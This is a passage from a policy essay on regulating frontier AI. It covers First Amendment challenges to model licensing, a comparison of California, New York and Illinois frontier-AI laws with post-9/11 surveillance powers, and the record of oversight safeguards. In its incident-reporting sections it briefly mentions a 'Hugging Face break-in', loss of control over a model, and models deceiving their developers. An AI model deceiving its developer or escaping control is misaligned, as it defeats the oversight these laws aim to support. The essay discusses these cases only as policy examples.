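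The comparison between Snuffle and Fable 5 is weaker when it comes to speech. Bernstein wanted other scientists to read Snuffle's source code, which filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything until someone added the missing hash function. Anthropic's customers never see Fable 5's code or weights, so EFF's argument has to rest on what people say and learn by using the model.

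### Weights, answers and access

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how a licensing law would fare in court. Aaron Scher works at MIRI, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, so the paper's concessions to free speech are somewhat more credible. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, because engineers write them in readable languages and discuss them with one another, but not a model's weights, because people don't use trillions of numbers to express ideas to each other.

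That is probably right about a commercial model, but the precedent is weaker than Mark and Scher suggest. They write that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code, but Judge Fletcher left the question open. Researchers also publish weights for others to study. Under the Third Circuit's approach, a university that releases a model for research might have a better claim than a company that sells access to one.

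A developer could argue instead that it expresses itself by deciding how the model behaves. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that social media companies exercise protected editorial judgment when they choose which posts to display. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) extends this reasoning to an AI company's choice of training data, alignment goals and guardrails. Elon Musk's xAI has made a similar claim against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, calling the development of a model an "expressive act" (JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*). In April 2026, after both sides asked to suspend the case's deadlines, a magistrate judge paused enforcement of the law without ruling on the speech claim (Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026)).

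*Moody* gives this argument uncertain support. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a company still makes an expressive choice if it leaves the decision to an AI. A model's answers may also surprise the people who trained it, which makes it harder to treat each answer as the company's own message.

The case for protecting a chatbot's answers is stronger if it rests on the rights of the people who read them. A federal judge in Orlando considered the question in a lawsuit over a 14-year-old's suicide. FIRE, a free speech group, quotes the judge as "not prepared to hold" that a chatbot's output was speech. But the judge let the chatbot company defend its users' right to receive the output, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

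FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warned that leaving AI output unprotected would give the government "almost limitless power" over what AI may tell people. EFF gave the example of a ban on chatbots that criticise the administration, which a court could strike down without deciding that chatbots have rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court relied on the recipients' rights when it protected Americans who wanted communist propaganda from abroad. Mark and Scher also expect courts to treat text that people create with AI as an amplified form of their own speech, and to protect it.

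Protecting a model's answers as speech does not give people a right to use every model. When Fable 5 became unavailable, Americans could still discuss any subject with other chatbots. The government could cite those alternatives to defend an ordinary rule about how people communicate, but they would help it less in a prior restraint case. Fletcher noted that Adam Smith wrote *The Wealth of Nations* without equations, and that this would not justify requiring economists to get a license to use them.

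Whether an approval law counts as a prior restraint may depend on whether judges compare it to a press licence or a building permit. Not every building law is a prior restraint just because a city could use one to block a hostile newspaper's printing plant. Officials rarely get the chance to use permits this way, so courts wait for evidence of abuse. A frontier developer, by contrast, would have to return to the same officials with every new model, and a chatbot's main function is to produce text, so an approval law looks more like a press licence. No court has decided the question, but Mark and Scher sensibly advise lawmakers to assume a high level of protection.

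### When a licensing scheme can survive

A prior restraint can still be constitutional. Maryland once required its censorship board to approve every film before a cinema could show it. Ronald Freedman showed a film without submitting it, and Maryland prosecuted him even though the state admitted that the board would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the procedure favoured the censor too heavily.

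The Court required three safeguards. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time. A court must be able to review the decision promptly. To stop the film, the censor must go to court and prove its case. Judges disagree about whether every licensing scheme needs the last safeguard.

Anthropic's draft bill comes close to the *Freedman* model because it puts the decision before a judge. Rasser's proposed agency has two of the model's safeguards, in its deadlines and its burden of proof. The FRONTIER Act is weaker by this measure because Commerce could act first and leave the company to sue. The Sanders-Casar pause is the hardest to defend because it has no fixed end.

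A licensing scheme also needs clear criteria, which are difficult to write for a technology that changes every few months. By Mark and Scher's account, a major federal rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 180 days in public comment and another 90 days in a final review, which is nearly a year on top of the time to draft it. An agency will be tempted to avoid this delay with broad language like "unacceptable risk", but Fletcher objected to a standard that vague in *Bernstein*. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from the White House reviews, which would shorten the process but remove a check on the agency.

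### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the magazine The Progressive planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, and the government asked a federal judge in Wisconsin to stop it. Eight years earlier, in the Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in that case that the government must show publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The Wisconsin judge found that the bomb article met this test and blocked it.

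The government dropped *United States v. The Progressive* after a newspaper, the Press Connection, published a letter with much of the same information. No higher court ruled on the order, so the case is weak precedent. But it shows that a judge may allow a prior restraint when the danger seems great enough.

Mark and Scher think a law that made AI research secret would probably have to meet the same legal test, because it would stop scientists from publishing their ideas. They think a licensing law for models would face an easier one. A requirement to test whether models help with biological weapons would probably count as regulating content, so the government would have to show that it was narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court accepted that kind of argument without proof of an imminent attack when it let the government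 forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution.

Mark and Scher expect judges to see biological weapons as a similar danger, but worry that losing control of an AI may seem too abstract. The Hugging Face break-in makes that risk easier to explain to a judge, though the break-in was far from a catastrophe.

The comparison with the bomb article also understates what a model can do. An article gives every reader the same information, while a model can answer follow-up questions and correct a weapon maker's mistakes. This is a good reason to treat the model partly as a tool. A model that runs on a company's servers is also easier to withdraw than a secret that another newspaper can print, although this is no longer true once the weights are public.

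### From a safety test to censorship

In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) describes how approval could become censorship. Officials might begin by asking a company to show that its model will not help build a cyberweapon. A later administration might ask it to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy". A company waiting to release its model might change it without telling anyone.

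Loesel's example is China, which began registering algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for public chatbots in 2023. Chinese regulators withhold approval until a model complies with "core socialist values". But China's 2023 rules already required AI services to uphold those values. The example shows that an approval system is an effective tool for a government that wants to censor, but it doesn't show that a narrow safety test will turn into censorship.

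There is little evidence of this happening in the United States. Nothing public suggests that Commerce asked Anthropic to change Fable 5's political answers. When the department partly lifted its controls, Secretary Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). But a private demand would leave few traces, and the federal government has had hardly any time to abuse its approval power, which Congress has never formally granted.

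American officials have tried to influence what AI models say. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order against "woke AI", directing federal agencies to buy only language models that met its standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A government has more freedom to choose what it buys than to decide what the public may use. Even so, the order makes it more plausible that a future official would use a licensing requirement to seek similar changes.

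The encryption rules provide better evidence of self-censorship. Fletcher cited a 1996 National Research Council report in which software vendors said they were "effectively at the mercy" of export officials, which gave them a strong incentive not to criticise the process in public. The companies knew they would need another licence, so they had this incentive even if no official threatened them.

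Holding developers liable in court after release also puts pressure on speech. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI?* points out that developers facing large damages for bad advice will restrict what their models say. They could remove some of the most useful information first. But a jury, unlike a licensing official, has to consider a particular answer and the harm it caused.

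### Testing what a model can do

Supporters of safety tests reply that an examiner can measure whether a model helps with weapons or hacking without considering its opinions. A test of whether a model can break into a bank's computers, for example, gives the same result whether the model praises or criticises the president. Mark and Scher contrast such tests with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests.

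David Inserra, a strong critic of AI regulation, agreed in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression* (Cato, 2024) that companies should stop their models from producing malware or instructions for biological weapons. He objected to vaguer goals, such as aligning AI with "human values", because someone has to decide whose values count. A law that listed specific dangerous abilities would avoid most of that problem.

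The reply is good but incomplete. A test about biological weapons can treat every political viewpoint equally and still restrict a subject, so the government would have to justify it carefully. Training a model to pass may also change answers that nobody meant to regulate. Mark and Scher cite research showing that safety training can worsen some political biases, and a cautious developer might make its model refuse ordinary biology questions. Examiners could reduce this risk by checking how often a model refuses harmless requests and by publishing the test so outsiders can see what it rewards.

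### Models that nobody has released

Helen Toner's point about models used inside companies would hold even if the tests were perfectly neutral. For example, a licence for public release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had not released the model behind it.

Rules for internal use would also raise fewer speech problems. Requiring a company to isolate a model during testing does not stop anyone from publishing or reading anything. The FRONTIER Act would cover internal use, but it would also create a much more contentious power over public release.

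Toner suggested giving officials early access and an advisory role instead of a veto. In the article that Encode carried, she said the federal cybersecurity agency CISA should have had early access to Mythos so it could help the operators of critical infrastructure prepare. Early access would not be a prior restraint if the company remained free to release the model, though Londoño's doubts about "voluntary" testing would apply too.

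## Do pre-deployment duties differ in kind from surveillance powers?

Early access of the sort Toner suggested would give officials information about an AI system, whereas the powers that grew after 2001 gave them information about people. Defenders of safety mandates think this difference makes the Patriot Act a poor precedent for a law on AI testing. Critics reply that officials could easily go from studying AI systems to collecting information about people, and that a government can also abuse its power over companies.

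### The case for a difference in kind

Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, complained that building an apartment block received more public oversight than building a frontier model. They wanted developers of the riskiest models to prove to a regulator that their products were safe enough, as makers of drugs and aircraft do. They expected such rules to reach only a "handful of well-resourced companies", because a frontier model would soon cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

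Timing strengthens this argument because a model has no public users before release. A developer can therefore meet a pre-deployment duty without knowing anything about its customers. By contrast, a phone company served with an FBI section 215 order for call records had records to hand over only because it had customers.

A duty to publish also gives information to the public instead of taking it, because citizens learn what a powerful company knows about the dangers of its own product. That appeals even to some people who dislike regulation. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compared the three state laws and called mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules.

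### The case against

Section 215 orders also applied to a few large firms, but the records covered millions of callers. A duty on a small number of companies can therefore still affect many of their customers.

Both kinds of power also let officials act on predictions. The NSA kept call records because some of them might help identify a terrorist, and California regulates the "foreseeable and material risk" of a disaster that no model has caused. Such predictions are hard to disprove because officials can credit the rule if nothing terrible happens.

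The legal standards are similar too. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission demand reports from salt producers. It said an agency may make such a demand if the agency has the authority, the demand is not too vague, and the information is "reasonably relevant". The Court would have allowed even a request based on "nothing more than official curiosity". Section 215 of the Patriot Act also used "relevant" as its standard.

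Officials can also use a disclosure law as leverage. According to R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion*, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, used investigative powers under a law requiring companies to disclose algorithmic pricing to send companies "threatening letters" and to call for more regulation of prices. R Street opposes such regulation, and attorneys general routinely write to companies about compliance. But the example shows that a disclosure law may give officials more power than its disclosure requirements suggest.

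### What the three states require

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. The law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for dangerous abilities, respond to the results, use outside evaluators and protect unreleased weights. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments by the day they release a new model.

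Developers must send two kinds of report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with wildfires and earthquakes. Roughly every three months, large developers must send it a summary of any assessment of the dangers of using their models internally. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours.

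Neither the framework nor the model needs official approval. The statute gives agencies no power to "unilaterally decide whether new AI products are safe", although R Street Institute's *America's AI future lies in the hands of California's governor* claims that it does. The developer chooses its own precautions. The state can seek a penalty if the developer ignores them, fails to file a required report or makes misleading statements about risk, but not because officials think a model is too dangerous to release.

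New York's RAISE Act began as a more demanding bill. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, replaced the entire original article. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York now requires the same frameworks and release reports as California. But developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains.

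New York also requires registration. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* explains that large developers will have to file a disclosure of their owners, addresses and contacts and pay a share of the office's costs to develop, deploy or run a frontier model in the state. This is the closest any of the three laws comes to a licence, but the filing covers the company's identity and not the model's safety, so officials have little to judge.

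Illinois copied most of this and added the annual audit. New York's legislature had passed a similar audit duty, but it was dropped during months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reported. DLA Piper (2026) found the three laws otherwise very similar in scope and substance. All three use the same computing threshold, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

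| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit in January 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Registration | No | Every two years | Disclosure to the state |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation, through a lawsuit by the attorney general | Lawsuit by the attorney general; $1,000 a day for a missing or false registration, after a hearing | Up to $3 million per violation, through the attorney general |

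The Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The state's reporting deadline and penalties come from Particle News' *Illinois passes SB315 requiring annual third-party audits for frontier AI*. More states may follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of an emerging consensus on published frameworks.

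### Six tests

It is more useful to compare laws by how they work than by whether they are called "safety" or "surveillance" laws. The relevant questions are who bears the duty, whose information reaches the state, whether the process is secret, how much discretion officials have, whether the people affected can go to court, and whether officials can use the power for other purposes.

| | Section 215 phone order | California | New York | Illinois |
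|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the duty | A few phone companies | A few AI developers | A few AI developers | A few AI developers |
| Whose information | Millions of callers' | The developer's | The developer's and its owners' | The developer's |
| Secrecy | Total until a leak | Frameworks public, incident reports confidential | Frameworks public, incident reports confidential | Frameworks public, some reports confidential |
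| Discretion | High | Low | Moderate, because the regulator writes rules | Low for officials; auditors judge compliance |
| Access to court | Almost none for callers | State must sue to collect a penalty | Hearing before a daily fine; otherwise the state must sue | State must sue to collect a penalty |
| Reuse | High | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

The clearest difference is in the row on whose information reaches the state. California does not ask developers who their users are or what they wrote. But an incident report must include a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and if someone had used the model in an attack, the developer might well name them, which the statute neither requires nor forbids.

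The difference is less clear on secrecy. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and from 2027 the public will get only an anonymised annual summary. A decent reason for this is that a report may describe an unfixed flaw. The developer at least knows what it has sent, and the law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a danger to the attorney general or a federal authority. It doesn't similarly protect them if they go to a newspaper, which is how the public learned that the NSA was collecting phone records.

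All three states' laws are weakest at limiting the reuse of reported information. California officials may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. They must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security, but the law doesn't limit what recipients may do with a report. New York's regulator may also share reports at its discretion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposed sending confidential reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use.

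Sharing makes sense for safety, because a dangerous model can cause harm across state borders. But it could also give federal officials information collected under a mild state law to use in exercising much harsher powers. In June the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic on a tip from Amazon. Next time, it could issue another export control directive based on a report that the developer was required to file.

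California's SB 53 does nothing about the government's own use of AI. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out "lawful activity of the federal government", and the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. It offers no protection against the AI surveillance by federal agencies that Guariglia fears, though it does not make that surveillance easier either.

### How a reporting duty grows

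The Hugging Face break-in might not have counted as an incident under California's law. Stolen weights or a loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured, and a catastrophe must involve at least 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer counts only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which LawAI thinks a developer cannot judge with confidence. OpenAI did report the break-in to the European Union's AI Office.

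A 2026 executive order directed California officials to recommend a broader definition of "incident". LawAI wants the definition to include every autonomous cyberattack by a model, along with near misses. It also wants the Office of Emergency Services to be able to add new kinds of incident by regulation, without a legislative vote, and to have the power to compel records and testimony and examine a developer's systems.

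These are reasonable responses to a law that may have missed the year's best-known AI accident. But they would raise officials' discretion in California from low to fairly high about a year after SB 53 passed. They could also extend investigations to users, because a failed attempt to get a model's help with a weapon is a near miss, and investigators would want to know who made the attempt.

Supporters have said openly that they want to go further. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out laws like SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call the law a "critical first step" that should not be the "final chapter". They explain that companies design their own safeguards, the government checks the companies' claims, and the resulting evidence will inform later policy. They also expect many governments to want proof of proper testing before allowing a model's release.

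This supports the critics' prediction that the laws will grow. It offers much less support for the comparison with section 215, which the executive expanded through a secret reading of one word. Californians can read the proposed changes now, and developers and civil liberties groups can lobby against them before the legislature votes. The exception is the proposal to let officials add new kinds of incident, because they could do so later without a vote.

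### Where the distinction weakens

The argument that a model has no users before release is incomplete, because officials can make approval depend on who the users will be. Anderljung and Korinek suggested that systems able to identify new pathogens might have to be open only to vetted researchers. To meet that condition, a company would have to check people's identities before giving them access, and would end up with a list of them. The duty would still come before release, and it might be wise, but it would concern users as well as the product.

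Classified testing raises a different problem, which is secrecy. Since 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, has tested some of Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge in a classified setting. Secrecy is hard to avoid because the test questions themselves could help someone build a bomb. The examiners learn about the model and not its users, so the tests pose little risk to users' privacy.

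But if a company needed to pass such a test before release, the public could not see the standard, the company might not learn why it had failed, and a judge might have to review the evidence in secret. An intelligence agency that tested a model for hacking ability would also learn about a tool it might want to use. A testing duty can therefore give officials a great deal of unaccountable power even if it gives them no access to citizens' records.

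A duty to report dangerous users does badly on nearly every test. Like the phone orders, it would fall on a few companies, but the reports would describe their customers, who could not object until after the police had the reports. It is in substance a surveillance power, even if a legislature puts it in an AI safety act. Among current state duties, California's 24-hour rule comes closest to this. It applies only to the few events that count as critical safety incidents, so a single user who threatens violence would rarely trigger it, though a broader definition could change that.

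Shutdown orders don't require access to anyone's records, but they resemble the post-9/11 powers in the discretion they give officials, who may act on a vague standard before a court has looked at the evidence. The Kill Switch Act would also extend this power from machines to people through a clause on suspending users.

### Inspecting a business, searching a person

American courts have long treated inspections that check whether a business follows the rules as administrative searches, which usually require less justification than searches for evidence of crime. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal workplace inspectors needed a warrant to enter an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm. But they could get one without suspecting the firm of a violation if they showed that they had chosen it under a neutral plan.

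In some industries, inspectors need no warrant. New York let police inspect junkyards that took cars apart, because thieves used them to get rid of stolen vehicles. Five officers visited Joseph Burger's yard in Brooklyn and asked for his licence and his record of cars and parts. He had neither, so they searched the yard and found stolen cars. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the search by six votes to three.

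The majority reasoned that the owner of a closely regulated business has a reduced expectation of privacy. It still set three conditions for an inspection without a warrant. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law must substitute for a warrant by giving owners notice of what to expect and limiting inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

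Justice William Brennan, dissenting, thought the police had used a licensing rule as a pretext to look for evidence of crime. The majority saw no constitutional problem with officers finding such evidence during a proper inspection, or with prosecutors using it. This is the most troubling part of the decision for a critic of safety mandates, because it allows one form of function creep as long as the original inspection was valid.

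The Court was stricter in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' names, addresses and vehicles and to show the records to any police officer on demand. A hotel keeper who refused could go to jail for six months. The Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four because hotels had no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before facing punishment. The city could easily have met this requirement by having officers issue administrative subpoenas, which would involve a judge only if the hotel objected.

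The city argued that hotels were closely regulated. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that the Court had recognised only four such industries (liquor, guns, mining and junkyards) and that running a hotel posed no comparable danger to the public.

The duties in the three state laws mostly fall outside these cases, because a company can publish a plan or file a report without having an inspector in its offices. LawAI's proposed power to examine systems and compel records would raise the question directly. If frontier AI counted as an ordinary industry, a developer could demand review before complying. If it counted as closely regulated, inspectors might need neither a warrant nor a subpoena, provided the statute met the conditions in *Burger*.

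A court could decide this either way. Legislatures regulate frontier models because they fear mass casualties, which makes the industry seem more like explosives than hotels. But frontier AI rules are barely a year old, while the Court in *Burger* could point to a long history of regulating junk dealers. A legislature would do better to provide for review in the statute than to rely on judges to add it.

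*Patel* also shows how little this law protects customers. The records were about the guests, but the hotel owners brought the case and won the right to object. A willing hotel can hand over its guest register, and a willing AI company can do the same with its logs. The law distinguishes inspecting a business from searching a person, but it often treats a business's records about a person as belonging to the business.

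### Boilers, medicines and aircraft

If product safety rules tend to turn into surveillance of the public, the pattern should be visible in older industries, where some rules are nearly two centuries old.

In April 1838 the boilers of the steamboat Moselle exploded at Cincinnati, killing about 150 people. That same year Congress required boat owners to have their boilers and hulls inspected, but it left local inspectors to decide what was safe. Boats kept exploding, and in 1852 Congress added pressure tests for boilers and licences for pilots and engineers. In 1871 it created a central inspection service. Inspectors did not need to know who the passengers were or where they were going.

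The engineers' licences later became a tool for political screening. The Coast Guard took over steamboat inspection in the 1940s. In 1950, after the Korean War began, Congress passed a port security law, which the Coast Guard used to screen merchant sailors for loyalty. Herbert Schneider, a marine engineer, could not get his licence validated without answering questions about his political views and associations. In *Schneider v. Smith* (1968), when the screening programme was about 17 years old, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not authorised the Coast Guard to hunt for "ideological strays".

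In this case, officials did use a safety licence for political purposes, but they needed a new security law to do it, and it affected the licence holders, not the passengers. AI laws that licensed individual researchers, or let only vetted people use certain models, would create the same opportunity, while a law that required tests of the model would not.

The history of drug regulation offers an argument for checking products early. In 1937 an American company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid antibiotic containing a poisonous solvent that killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The law did not require safety tests before sale, so the FDA had to recover the bottles afterwards. Its inspectors used sales slips and prescriptions to trace individual patients, sometimes to their homes. The following year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling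 them. Testing the solvent first would have saved the patients' lives without anyone having to look through their prescriptions.

But drug approval has sometimes led to records on patients. Isotretinoin, an acne medicine, can cause severe birth defects. Since 2006 the FDA has allowed its sale only under a programme in which every patient must register, and patients who could become pregnant must take regular pregnancy tests. The medical reason is strong, and the manufacturers run the registry, but the FDA still used its power over a drug to require patients to enter a database. A regulator could similarly require people to register before using an AI model that is useful for virology.

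Aircraft safety rules have mostly been used to regulate aircraft rather than to monitor people. The Federal Aviation Administration must approve a design before an airline can fly it, and officials learn about wings and engines from the review. Passenger watchlists grew out of separate security laws. But one safety rule has also made it easier to track people. Since 2020, most planes in busy American airspace have had to broadcast their position, which helps to prevent collisions. Anyone with a cheap receiver can pick up the signals. Hobbyists use them to follow celebrities' private jets, and some airports have used them to bill pilots for landing.

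The record is therefore fairly reassuring about rules on how companies design and test a product, which did not lead governments to watch the public. Problems arose when a rule applied to the people who operated or used the product, or required the product to keep sending out information after it was sold.

AI fits this pattern, except that its records can be personal. Inspecting a boiler reveals nothing about the passengers, but a chatbot's logs may contain details of users' illnesses, debts and quarrels. An inspector who examines a model before release sees none of this, while one who investigates an incident afterwards may find it hard to avoid. Most of the privacy risk in the state laws therefore arises after release, and LawAI's amendments would add to that post-release risk.

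### Kind or design?

On privacy, the difference in kind is between individual duties, not whole laws. One test is whether a company with no customers could comply in full. Such a company could publish a framework, test whether a model helps with biological weapons or undergo an Illinois audit. It could not report dangerous users or restrict a model to vetted researchers, because it would have no users to report or vet. One statute can impose both kinds of duty, and an amendment can add the second kind to a law that began with only the first.

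Whether pre-deployment duties differ from surveillance powers in the executive power they grant depends on how the law is designed. Even a company with no customers could face a secret test, a vague standard or an order to shut down, and the officials responsible could have motives other than safety. The post-9/11 record is a fair warning about these risks, even for a law that collects nothing about the public. The three state laws raise little concern about executive power, mainly because their drafters gave officials few decisions to make.

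Defenders are therefore right that the state laws, as they stand, differ from surveillance powers, but the word "safety" will not keep them different. California could protect much of that difference by adding two limits that SB 53 currently lacks: a ban on naming users in incident reports unless a judge approves, and a ban on agencies that receive the reports using them for anything except safety.

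## Which safeguards keep an emergency power within bounds?

Limits like the two suggested for California need somebody to enforce them. After 2001, Congress relied on expiry dates, a secret court, a privacy board and inspectors general. A few recipients of secret orders also went to court themselves. People drafting AI laws now propose versions of nearly all these safeguards, and there are 25 years of evidence about how well the originals worked.

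### Expiry dates

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless Congress renews it. In 2001 Congress put sunset clauses on 16 of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions. It never set an end date for some of the other powers it granted or widened that autumn.

| Power | First expiry date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of the 16 temporary Patriot Act provisions | End of 2005 | Congress made them permanent in 2006 |
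| Section 215 | End of 2005 | Congress extended it repeatedly, narrowed it in 2015 and let it lapse in 2020 |
| Section 702 | End of 2012 | Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024 and let it lapse in 2026 |
| National security letters | None | Still in force |
| Delayed-notice warrants | None | Still in force |
| 2001 force authorisation | None | Still in force |

Congress usually renewed powers that were due to expire, and a deadline could even prompt it to make a power permanent. Even so, expiry dates gave Congress occasions to revise the law. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* explains that every renewal of Section 702 set a new expiry date, and that Congress generally made its changes to the law when renewing it.

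Section 702 let intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate court order for each target. If an American has written to one of those targets, the FBI can search the collected messages for that American without a warrant. It made 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 5,518 in 2024, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). ODNI attributes the low recent numbers largely to technical controls and to staff being careful about the rules in the 2024 renewal. Some of those rules made law of steps the FBI had already taken, and the approaching renewal vote had given it a good reason to take them. The count rose by about a third in 2025, to 7,413, which ODNI calls a slight increase.

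The lapse in 2026 had as much to do with personnel as with privacy. Congress had already moved the deadline from April to 12 June when President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, to run the intelligence agencies temporarily. Democratic support for renewal then collapsed (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). The deadline let Congress withhold a power from officials it did not trust, which it cannot do in the same way with national security letters.

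The lapse of Section 702 has changed very little so far. The surveillance court approved a year of collection on 17 March 2026, and the law lets existing approvals run until they expire, so the agencies can continue until March 2027. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) notes that the lapse has not yet led to disaster. That is weak evidence that the country can do without Section 702, because the collection never stopped.

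Intelligence officials asked Congress in November to restore the law. Senator Mike Rounds wants to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants to finish before January because "it's going to be a very different 702" next year (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Demand Progress and 26 other groups oppose using the defence bill for that reason. The matter was still undecided on 20 November.

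Two Republican committee chairmen, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, have also suggested a way around the deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) describes a letter in which they urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, authorising surveillance to fill the gap. An AI shutdown power with a sunset clause would have the same two weaknesses unless the statute stated when existing orders end and barred officials from doing the same thing under another law.

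### A court that hears one side

Between 1979 and 2012 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved about 33,900 surveillance applications and refused 11. Critics called it a rubber stamp. The figures for 2025 show more scrutiny when drafts are counted rather than final applications. The Justice Department (2026) told Congress that the government filed 254 final applications for surveillance or searches, and that the court modified eight of the surveillance orders. The federal courts' administrators count the drafts that the government must submit at least a week before the final applications. By their count, judges granted 157 of 257 as proposed, changed 82, denied 15 in part and denied three outright, so 39 percent were not granted as proposed.

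However, the judges can scrutinise only what the government tells them. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The department later conceded that at least two of the four orders had been invalid. The inspector general then examined 25 other applications and found apparent errors or unsupported facts in every one, although the department considered nearly all of these problems minor.

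The court also struggled to control the phone records programme. In 2009 the government told it that the NSA had been comparing new call records with an alert list of 17,835 phone numbers, of which only 1,935 met the court's standard of suspicion. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that a critical part of the privacy rules had "never functioned effectively". The court did not write or publish a full opinion on why section 215 allowed the programme until 2013, seven years after first approving it.

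Congress responded in 2015 by letting the court appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government. Disclosure of the court's orders is still slow. Cotton and Senator Mark Warner, who lead the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the administration to release the court's March 2026 order within 15 days, but nobody outside government had seen it by early December.

### Watchdogs a president can fire

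The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board produced the most useful official account of the phone records programme, but produced it late. After Congress made the board independent in 2007, it had no members for more than four years.

In its 2023 review of Section 702, the board found that the agencies had not shown that searching for Americans without a warrant had "nearly as significant value" as the programme as a whole. The finding bears directly on this year's argument over warrants. In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it with one member when it needs three to act. A district judge ruled two of the removals unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls the board "gutted" and says it can no longer issue critical reports of this kind.

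Inspectors general have a better record because they work inside the agencies and can read the files. Without them, the public would know much less about the FBI's errors in national security letters or the Page applications. They also found that the FBI had obtained phone records with more than 700 "exigent letters", which often claimed an emergency that did not exist. The FBI stopped using these letters. But the inspectors general reported the abuses years after they happened, and they have no power to block anything. They are also easy to remove. Trump fired about 17 in January 2025 without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice. A judge later found the firings unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors general.

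A new AI watchdog inside the executive branch would have the same problem. Congress could instead create one that reports to Congress, as it did with the Government Accountability Office.

### Eleven years under a gag order

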